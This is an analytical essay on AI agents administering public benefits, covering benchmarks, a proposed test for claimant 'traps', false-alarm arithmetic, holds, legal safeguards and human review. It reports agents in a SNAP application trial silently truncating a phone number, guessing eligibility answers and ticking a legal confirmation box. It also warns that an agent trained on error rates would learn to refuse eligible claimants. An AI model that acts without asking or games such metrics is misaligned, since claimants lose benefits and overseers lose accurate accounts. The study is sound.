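The closest existing test of whether agents foresee dead ends uses planning puzzles. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates four language models, with several prompting methods and agent designs, on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. A hidden formal model determines whether each step is allowed and whether any plan can succeed.

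The best combination solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan before acting, but no agent solved more than 40 percent when it had to act step by step. The systems almost never called a solvable task impossible, but they recognised fewer than 10 percent of the impossible tasks. An AI administrator that performed the same way would raise few false alarms but miss more than nine traps in ten. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from an earlier generation, so the newest models may do much better.

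Models can also report a problem that isn't there. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested four open models on logic puzzles whose statements refer to one another in a circle but have exactly one consistent answer. The models wrongly called these puzzles contradictory 31 percentage points more often than near-identical puzzles without the circle.

Bae's circular puzzles have an answer that step-by-step reasoning never reaches, but a claimant who can't get a document step by step can't get it at all. Virginia's current identity rules are closer to another group of Bae's items, which refer to themselves but can be settled step by step. Models called those items contradictory 23.4 points less often than similar items that could not be settled this way. A test for traps should still include circular rules that a claimant can get round, to check that agents don't call rules a trap just because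 they are circular.

Circular requirements may be harder to notice when they involve more than one agency. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) predicts that a language model that audits Greek bills will probably miss circular references between two documents, because the chain is too long to fit in the text the model can consider at once. This prediction is based on inspecting the model's output, and experts have not yet tested it.

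### Conversations about benefits

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced BeNYfits, a test based on 82 benefit programmes and other opportunities in New York City. An agent questions a simulated household and decides what it qualifies for. The researchers wrote a small computer program for each opportunity to supply the correct answer. They scored agents by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent misses programmes a household qualifies for or names ones the household doesn't.

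GPT-4o scored 35.7 on BeNYfits when the researchers had it reason before each step, about the same as random guessing. Their own system, ProADA, turned the rules into code and asked for each fact the code needed. It scored 55.6 with a similar number of questions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but ProADA's inability to recover when a user answered "I don't know" matters for traps, because a claimant with missing records may often have to give that answer. BeNYfits also does not test whether a household could recover from a refusal, only whether it qualifies today.

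*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find an alternative. Seven models helped simulated users choose among 3,971 social services in Indiana. In half of the 240 conversations, no service matched the user's first request, so the agent had to ask what the user could change. Every model did worse in these conversations. GPT-5.4 chose the right services in 55.8 percent of them, compared with 72.5 percent of the others, and Qwen3.7-Max fell from 82.5 to 52.5 percent. An agent helping a trapped claimant would need the same skill to find other proof when an employer's letter is unavailable.

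Users who contradicted themselves were even harder to handle. GPT-5.4 chose correctly for 81 percent of straightforward users but only 19 percent of those who contradicted themselves, although these users would have given the right fact if it had asked.

Agents that work for claimants can also make mistakes that lead to traps. In April 2026, Propel, a company whose app shows people their SNAP balance, published *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, which describes an informal trial it ran. Staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in online applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant, without submitting them. Both agents found the right websites, and Claude noticed that a bank statement did not match the balance on the form.

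The phone number supplied had an extra digit. Both agents entered the first ten digits without asking, although Claude had noticed the mistake. They also guessed answers that could affect eligibility and ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement. Neither finished within an hour without help. An applicant with the wrong phone number on file could miss the required interview and be denied on procedural grounds, without knowing that the agent had caused it.

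### What published benchmarks leave out

No published benchmark tests the whole task of noticing that a claimant will be trapped, acting on it, and checking months later whether the claimant got the benefit.

| Test | What it measures | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAbstain | Whether an agent holds back when a task is unsound | What another person can do afterwards |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether an agent checks an assumption before an irreversible action | Eligibility rules and deadlines |
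| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Whether an agent recognises an impossible task | Claimants, costs and time limits |
| BeNYfits | Whether an agent decides eligibility correctly | Refusals, appeals and new applications |
| HoosierHelp | Whether an agent finds an alternative service | Whether the user receives help |

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked against expert labels, to screen more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. None met all their criteria, which included realistic public-sector work made up of connected tasks, and reporting of cost and fairness. Only eight benchmarks covered connected tasks specific to the public sector, in courts, climate finance, logistics and security. Only 1.9 percent of the papers reported any measure of fairness, so most existing scores would not show whether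 an agent misses more traps for one group of claimants than for another.

### A proposed test for traps

The proposed test would use pairs of cases that differ in one fact, as AgentAbstain does, but here that fact would determine whether the claimant has a way out.

| Claimant is trapped | Claimant has a way out |
|---|---|
| Her employer has closed, and the agency accepts only its letter | Her employer has closed, but the agency also accepts bank records |
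| Each of two documents requires the other, and he has neither | The same rules apply, but he has a transcript and a Medicaid card that can replace one of them |
| A licence suspension would cost a driver the job that pays his fine | The same suspension would not affect his job, which is on a bus route |
| The only interview slots fall during her shifts | The office also offers an evening slot |

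Both cases in the first pair mention a closed employer, so an agent could not pass just by reacting to those words. A rule checker would label each case using the coded rules, the claimant's documents, a deadline and a cost limit. People who know the programme should review a sample of the labels, because a correct answer would be marked wrong if the code left out an exit.

Some programmes should appear only in the test. Developers could invent them, with unfamiliar names and rules, so that an agent could not rely on what it remembers about real ones such as Medicaid. They should also keep at least one kind of trap out of training. For example, an agent that had practised only on missing documents would then have to recognise a self-defeating penalty for the first time. Using new cases in each round of testing would stop models from learning published answers.

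The simulation would continue for six months after the agent's decision. Claimants would sometimes move, miss calls, contradict themselves or not know an answer. To compare two agents fairly, the simulator should give both the same chance events, so that a letter lost for one agent is also lost for the other.

Separate runs would distinguish the three abilities. In one, the agent would process the case without being asked any questions. In another, the tester would ask whether the claimant could still get the benefit in time, and how. In a third, the tester would ask which actions the agency could undo and which the claimant could undo. Each run should start afresh, because the questions would alert the agent to the problem. If an agent explained a trap correctly when asked but closed the same case when not asked, it would have failed to act on what it could work out.

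The test would report five scores:

| Score | How to measure it | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of trapped claimants the agent identifies | Treating a dead end as an ordinary closure |
| False alarms | Share of other claimants it calls trapped | Flagging every closed employer |
| Real exit | The checker follows the steps the agent recommends | Inventing a form or an exemption |
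| Action | The log of what the agent did, in order | Closing a case and then claiming to have paused it |
| Outcome | Whether a claimant who qualifies has the benefit by their deadline | Giving the right help too late |

A single combined score could hide a serious fault, since an agent might make up for recommending false exits by processing easy cases quickly. The test would also need a realistic simulator. If the simulator's designers overlooked an obstacle, it would be missing from both the checker and the simulated claimants' cases.

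### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if traps are rare. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 1 percent of them would trap someone. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity catches 900 of the 1,000 traps. If its specificity is 95 percent, it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000 decisions, or 4,950. About 15 percent of its 5,850 flags are therefore correct.

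If $p$ is the share of decisions that are traps, $d$ the sensitivity and $s$ the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

Nobody knows the true share of traps, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Traps | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Flags that are right | Traps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 5,850 | 900 (15%) | 100 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 5,940 | 990 (17%) | 10 |
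| 1% | 90% | 99% | 1,890 | 900 (48%) | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 5,085 | 90 (2%) | 10 |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 9,250 | 4,500 (49%) | 500 |

Raising specificity from 95 to 99 percent removes four-fifths of the false alarms. Raising sensitivity to 99 percent saves 90 more people from traps and barely changes the workload.

A detector can be worth using even if most of its flags are false alarms. If an official takes ten minutes to check each flag, 5,850 flags take 975 hours, or 65 minutes for each trap found. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend to keep someone from losing medical coverage.

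A second check could reduce officials' work. Suppose a rule checker examines every flagged case, confirms 95 percent of the real traps and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms. Officials would then receive 1,350 cases, of which 855, or 63 percent, would be real traps. The improvement would be smaller if the agent and the checker tended to make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on code that left out the same exemption.

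These figures also affect how large a test must be. If an agent correctly passes 190 of 200 cases that have a way out, its measured specificity is 95 percent, but the true figure could easily be 92 or 98 percent. An agency making 100,000 decisions could therefore face about 2,000 to 8,000 false alarms. Narrowing the uncertainty to half a percentage point either way would take about 7,300 such cases.

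Most of those cases should be ordinary. The paired cases are good for testing whether an agent understands traps, but they are deliberately hard to tell apart, so they would probably produce a higher false alarm rate than a normal caseload. A random sample of ordinary cases gives a better estimate of the workload.

### Monitoring an agent in use

Once an agent is handling real cases, a sudden drop in enrolment can reveal a serious fault, but a small trap will not show up in the totals. Suppose a county has 10,000 claimants and normally closes about 500 cases a month. Chance could easily move that number by 40 in either direction, so 20 wrongful closures would not stand out. If all 20 came from a group of 40 claimants whose employers had recently shut down, the agency would see 22 closures in that group instead of the usual two. The agency should therefore break closures down by the stated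 reason and by events such as an employer shutting down or a change of address.

Repeat applications are also useful, especially when the agency closes a case over paperwork and soon approves the same person again. A rise in these approvals suggests the agency is closing the cases of people who still qualify. A fall is harder to interpret, because it could mean the agency is making fewer mistakes or fewer people can get back in. Calling some of the people who did not return would help show which is happening.

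AI tools may also change how many applications people send. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or other reputable sources linked changes in demand for a government service to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. The study does not establish that AI caused the increases. But if a claimant's own agent can reapply every day, the number of applications will be a poor measure of how many people are in difficulty, so an agency should count the people who return and the share it approves.

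Claimants may notice that their benefits have stopped before the agency realises that the closure was a mistake. More than five million people a month use Propel's app, and many first learn there that a deposit has not arrived, according to Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. The usual cause is an administrative or paperwork problem. A balance check on the normal payment day suggests that the claimant didn't expect payments to stop. With suitable privacy rules, a cluster of such checks could prompt the agency to review recent closures.

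Agencies also need to look for traps that the agent did not flag. In the example of 100,000 decisions, the detector misses 100 traps among 94,150 unflagged decisions, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. If all 100 were among 4,000 unflagged closures, a random sample of 1,000 closures would contain about 25. Reviewing closures would then find far more missed traps for the same effort, but it would not find people stuck in open cases.

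Finally, an agency can regularly run test cases with known answers through a copy of the live system. A model's behaviour can change without notice, as it did in the tests of layered exceptions. If the agent recognised 180 of 200 traps last week and only 150 this week, the agency could immediately stop the agent from closing cases. The same fault might take months to show up in enrolment figures.

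## What an AI administrator should do when it finds a trap

Detecting a trap helps a claimant only if somebody acts on it. Suppose an agent reads Ruth Keller's file five days before her deadline and works out that nobody can write the employer's letter she needs. It could respond in several ways, some of which require powers that an agency may not want to give to software.

### Seven responses to Keller's case

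The table lists the responses roughly in order of the authority they need. It adds two invented facts to Keller's case: her bank statement shows $1,100 in wages for March, and a liquidator now holds the cleaning firm's records.

| Response | Authority it needs | What it would mean for Keller |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the way out | Permission to give advice | Tell her that the liquidator may have her timesheets |
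| Fetch the missing evidence | Permission to contact other people about her case | Request the timesheets from the liquidator |
| Choose a lawful alternative | Power to choose among the tests in the rules | Assess her on income instead of hours |
| Delay the harmful step | Power to pause a deadline | Keep her covered for another 30 days |
| Escalate | An official with the power to decide differently | Ask a supervisor to accept the bank statement as proof of work |
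| Report the rule as defective | Policy staff with the power to change it | Propose accepting bank statements whenever an employer has closed |
| Depart from the rule | A legal power to make exceptions | Approve her without the proof the rule requires |

Escalating and reporting come late in the list because they draw on an official's authority. The agent itself needs very little to do either.

The third response could solve the problem immediately. Federal rules accept an income of $580 a month in place of 80 hours of work, and Keller earned $1,100. If her state accepts bank statements as proof of income, she meets the rule as written and needs no exception.

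If the state doesn't accept them, the agent has to combine responses. The liquidator may take weeks to reply and a supervisor may need more than five days, so somebody has to pause the deadline. The agent should report the rule whatever happens to Keller, because the firm's other cleaners may face the same demand. It should also check that she has time to follow its advice, because a new application would come too late for her.

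### The argument for holding a decision

A hold keeps a claimant's benefit running past a deadline until an official has looked at the case. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The agent can foresee that closing the case will harm someone who probably qualifies.
2. The harm is hard to undo.
3. A lawful alternative exists, or a reviewer who could decide differently.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

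Keller's case only partly satisfies the first premise. The agent can be almost certain that the case will close, because a coded rule will close it on a known date. The agent is less certain that she qualifies, because her payroll record is empty. The bank statement makes it much more likely that she worked, so an agent should look for evidence before it asks for a hold.

The second premise depends on what the claimant stands to lose. Keller could go weeks without medicine, but a late rebate does little lasting harm to a household with savings, so it would rarely justify a hold.

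Without the third premise, a hold only postpones the closure. If a statute allowed only an employer's letter as proof, the supervisor would have to close the case too. A few extra days might still let Keller refill her prescription or find a lawyer, but that would justify only a short delay.

The fourth premise can be put in numbers. Waiting costs the agency benefit money only if Keller does not qualify, because otherwise it owed her the coverage anyway. Let $q$ be the chance that she qualifies, $B$ the monthly cost of her coverage, $m$ the length of the hold in months and $r$ the cost of the review. Let $H$ be the harm of a wrongful closure and $s$ the chance that a hold would prevent it. A hold is worthwhile when

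$$q\,s\,H > (1-q)\,B\,m + r$$

Suppose coverage costs $500 a month, the hold lasts one month, the review costs $20, and a hold would prevent the harm 80 percent of the time.

| Chance that she qualifies | Harm needed to justify a hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | $97 |
| 50% | $675 |
| 10% | $5,875 |

Nobody can price the harm exactly, but a single day in an American hospital usually costs more than $675. The agent could therefore justify a hold for Keller even if it thought she had only an even chance of qualifying.

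A hold often prolongs the harm to new applicants, who receive nothing while the agency waits. They need a provisional approval instead. A hold can also endanger other people, as it would if an agency delayed suspending a dangerous driver's licence.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that holding the decision would be good policy. The agency still has to give the agent the power to do it, and the law has to let the agency extend the deadline.

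### A hearing before benefits stop

The U.S. Supreme Court made much the same argument part of constitutional law in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before cutting them off, and let them send a written statement to a senior official. They could put their case in person only at a hearing after payments had stopped. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but officials did not keep to these deadlines.

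Recipients who won at the hearing got back all the money the city had wrongly withheld. The Court ruled that this was not enough, because stopping aid during a dispute could take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to concentrate on finding food and shelter is less able to challenge the decision. The majority accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never recover the money. It concluded that prompt hearings could reduce this cost and that the needs of eligible recipients clearly outweighed it.

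Before payments stop, a recipient must receive notice of the reasons and a chance to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must give reasons, identify the evidence and have taken no part in the original decision. By the same reasoning, an agency should not use a second copy of a model to review the first copy's decision.

The ruling would help Keller less than it seems to. A hearing can correct a mistake about the facts or the rules, but the stated reason for closing her case, that no proof arrived, is true. If the hearing officer may consider only whether proof arrived, Keller keeps her coverage until the hearing and then loses it. She needs a hearing where the officer can also consider whether she worked.

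The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit, but it does not help new applicants, who have no payments to keep. It also does not cover every programme. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing.

### Objections to holding and bending rules

Lawmakers sometimes intend to shut people out, and the agent should then apply the rule and explain it to the person excluded. The bar on marketplace subsidies for people who fail the Medicaid work requirement may be an example. If so, an agent that treated it as a mistake would be overriding Congress. Keller's case is different because Congress made coverage conditional on work, and she worked. Where the law is unclear, a hold gives an official time to decide what it means.

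Two people in the same position could also get different results because the agent noticed only one of them. Consistency requires the agency to treat Keller like the firm's other cleaners, including those whose files contain no note about the closure, but it can treat her differently from someone whose employer can still write a letter. If a supervisor accepts Keller's bank statement, the agency should publish that decision and search its open and recently closed cases for others it covers.

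Leniency can also invite fraud. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg*, warned that the government would have to keep paying people who had deliberately cheated, with no prospect of getting the money back. An agency can limit this risk by checking that the employer has closed, allowing only one hold for each problem, and ending each hold after 30 days.

Black also predicted that governments would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before letting them in, leaving needy people destitute while they waited. This objection is harder to answer, because an agency that can't remove people quickly has a reason to be stricter at the start. If it introduces holds, it should track whether new applicants wait longer.

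Too many flags could overwhelm the officials who review them, especially since most may be false alarms. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, who described heavy workloads and colleagues who saw overseeing faulty digital tools as one more burden. Specialist oversight units usually became involved when a project changed and seldom followed it continuously afterwards. The six officials were recruited through a course on AI and cannot represent every agency, but offices like theirs would struggle to handle daily escalations.

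Grouping cases by cause would reduce the load. If 40 cleaners lost the same employer, one official could decide what proof to accept from all of them. The agent should also send cases in order of how soon each claimant will start to suffer harm.

An agent that bends rules also takes a power that nobody gave it. Voters can remove legislators and courts can review officials' decisions, but neither could easily supervise thousands of small exceptions made by software. Unrecorded exceptions would also hide a bad rule from the people who could change it. An agent should therefore leave exceptions to officials. These objections apply less to a hold that the agency has authorised, because the agent logs it and an official can end it at any time. An agent can also exceed its authority by refusing mechanically. If the manual lets staff accept other proof, an agent that never considers any has made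 the rule stricter.

A software update could change how strictly an agency applies a rule without any official deciding that it should. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring agencies to follow a legal process when an update in effect amends the rule a system applies. An update that doubled or halved the number of holds might be such an amendment.

### Hardship clauses

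An official also needs legal authority to depart from a rule. Dutch administrative law has long required authorities to depart from their own policy rules when special circumstances would make the result disproportionate. This requirement did not protect parents in the childcare benefit scandal, because courts read the statute itself as requiring full repayment. In October 2019 the Council of State, a high administrative court, abandoned that reading. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the law on income-related benefits, which allows the minister to remedy serious unfairness in particular cases or groups of cases.

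A clause that covers groups works well for traps, because one decision can release everyone caught by the same defect. An agent could find the people affected and prepare the file, and the minister's officials would decide. If claimants have to ask for relief themselves, those who don't know about the clause will get nothing.

Discretion also carries risks. Much of the harm in the Dutch scandal came from how officials treated parents they suspected. A hardship clause gives officials more discretion, so the agency should record whom they help and whom they refuse.

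### Benefit decisions under the EU AI Act

European law regulates the AI system as well as the decision. The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Its *Recital 58* explains that claimants typically depend on these benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

The European Commission's examples of systems outside this category include one that uses anonymised data to suggest services and pre-fill applications, and another that only recommends which official should assess a case. An agent that only passed Keller's file to a supervisor might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that also paused or closed her case probably would not, since it would affect whether she kept her benefit.

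The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that the European Union adopted this year moved the date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards, guidance and national regulators were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so an agency could install a new copy of an old system in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.

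Public authorities will have to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal summary. An agency could also use that assessment to check whether its rules leave people with no way out, although the regulation does not specifically require this.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The article still applies from August 2, 2026, but the provisions that classify benefit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether claimants can use the right before then. An explanation would also help Keller only if it covered what she could do next, and "No proof received" gives only the reason for the closure.

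### Making human review work

Escalation is useless if the official confirms whatever the software recommends. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, examines why this happens. Its guidance draws on earlier research and a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and benefit recipients, but it does not include a new experiment.

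The reviewed research gives little reason to assume that adding a person will catch mistakes. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice is, even after training. They often follow bad advice despite evidence that it is wrong, and they follow it more readily when it matches a stereotype. They may also fail to act when the software gives no warning. Hearing officers often defer to the system or have no other criteria left to apply.

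It can help if an official sees the evidence before the agent's finding. In one cited study, wrong advice influenced people less if they had made their own judgement first. Keller's supervisor could read the notes and bank statement, record a view, and only then see the agent's finding. The supervisor still needs to see the finding, because someone who reads the file without help may not notice that every route back requires the same missing letter.

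Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend changes to the reviewer's job:

- Agencies should make clear whether staff can overrule the system completely or only adjust its answer.
- Staff need enough time for each case, and incentives that do not reward speed.
- Managers should track when staff overrule the system, and investigate if the rate suddenly drops.
- Senior staff should correct a recurring fault in the system, so that caseworkers don't have to fix it one case at a time.

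If staff rarely overrule the agent, the agent could usually be right, or staff could have stopped reading the files. An agency could find out which by giving reviewers invented cases in which the agent's recommendation is plainly wrong.

If officials can't review cases in time, the report suggests that agencies consider presuming a decision in the claimant's favour. Keller would then keep her coverage if her 30-day hold ended before anyone had read her file. Missouri's software did the opposite in *Holmes v. Knodell*, denying applicants the agency had not managed to interview. Under the presumption, the agency pays for its own backlog, unless it later recovers the money from honest claimants.

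All this requires staff. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of proper oversight to offset some of the savings that lead agencies to buy AI. They acknowledge that existing research does not settle which kinds of review work best for benefits.

### What the payment-error rule rewards

Financial pressure may discourage a state from holding doubtful cases. Starting in October 2027, most states will have to share SNAP costs once their payment error rate reaches 6 percent, although a Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay this rule. In a state that issues $2 billion in benefits, another $2 million in errors could raise the rate from 5.9 to 6 percent and cost the state $100 million.

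Suppose a claimant is 90 percent likely to qualify for $300 a month, but her proof is missing. Approving her adds an average of $30 a month to the state's measured errors, while refusing her adds nothing because the error rate covers only households that receive benefits. Refusal costs her an average of $270 a month, but an agent trained to minimise the error rate would learn to refuse her.

States can also reduce errors by checking cases before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways to choose which cases to check, using federal records of cases that auditors had re-examined. The table covers the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6 percent in the simulation.

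| Method | How reviewers choose what to check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | They search the cases most likely to contain errors | 25 |
| AI flags | They check specific discrepancies that a language model finds in the documents | 19 |
| Both | They check flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then search the others | 26 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Flags alone did worst because documents rarely show claimants' unreported income.

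No language model read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the documents, that 80 percent of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80 percent of the real errors. At those rates, each correction takes about 8 minutes. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary check takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction takes 20 minutes if every case checked contains an error, and longer otherwise. Much of the cost advantage therefore comes from the assumptions, though the combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time.

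The simulation also did not measure wrongful refusals, slower approvals or extra requests for documents, all of which Chohlas-Wood says real trials should track. Suppose a flag leads a reviewer to ask for another payslip. The payslip might correct the payment, or the claimant might be unable to get one and lose her benefit. Either result could lower the state's error rate. Before the reviewer sends the request, an AI administrator could check whether the claimant can get the payslip and suggest other proof if she can't.

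Federal reviewers already check samples of refusals and closures and calculate a separate error rate for them, but that rate does not affect what a state pays. If Congress included it in the cost-sharing formula, states would have a financial reason to avoid wrongful refusals as well as overpayments.
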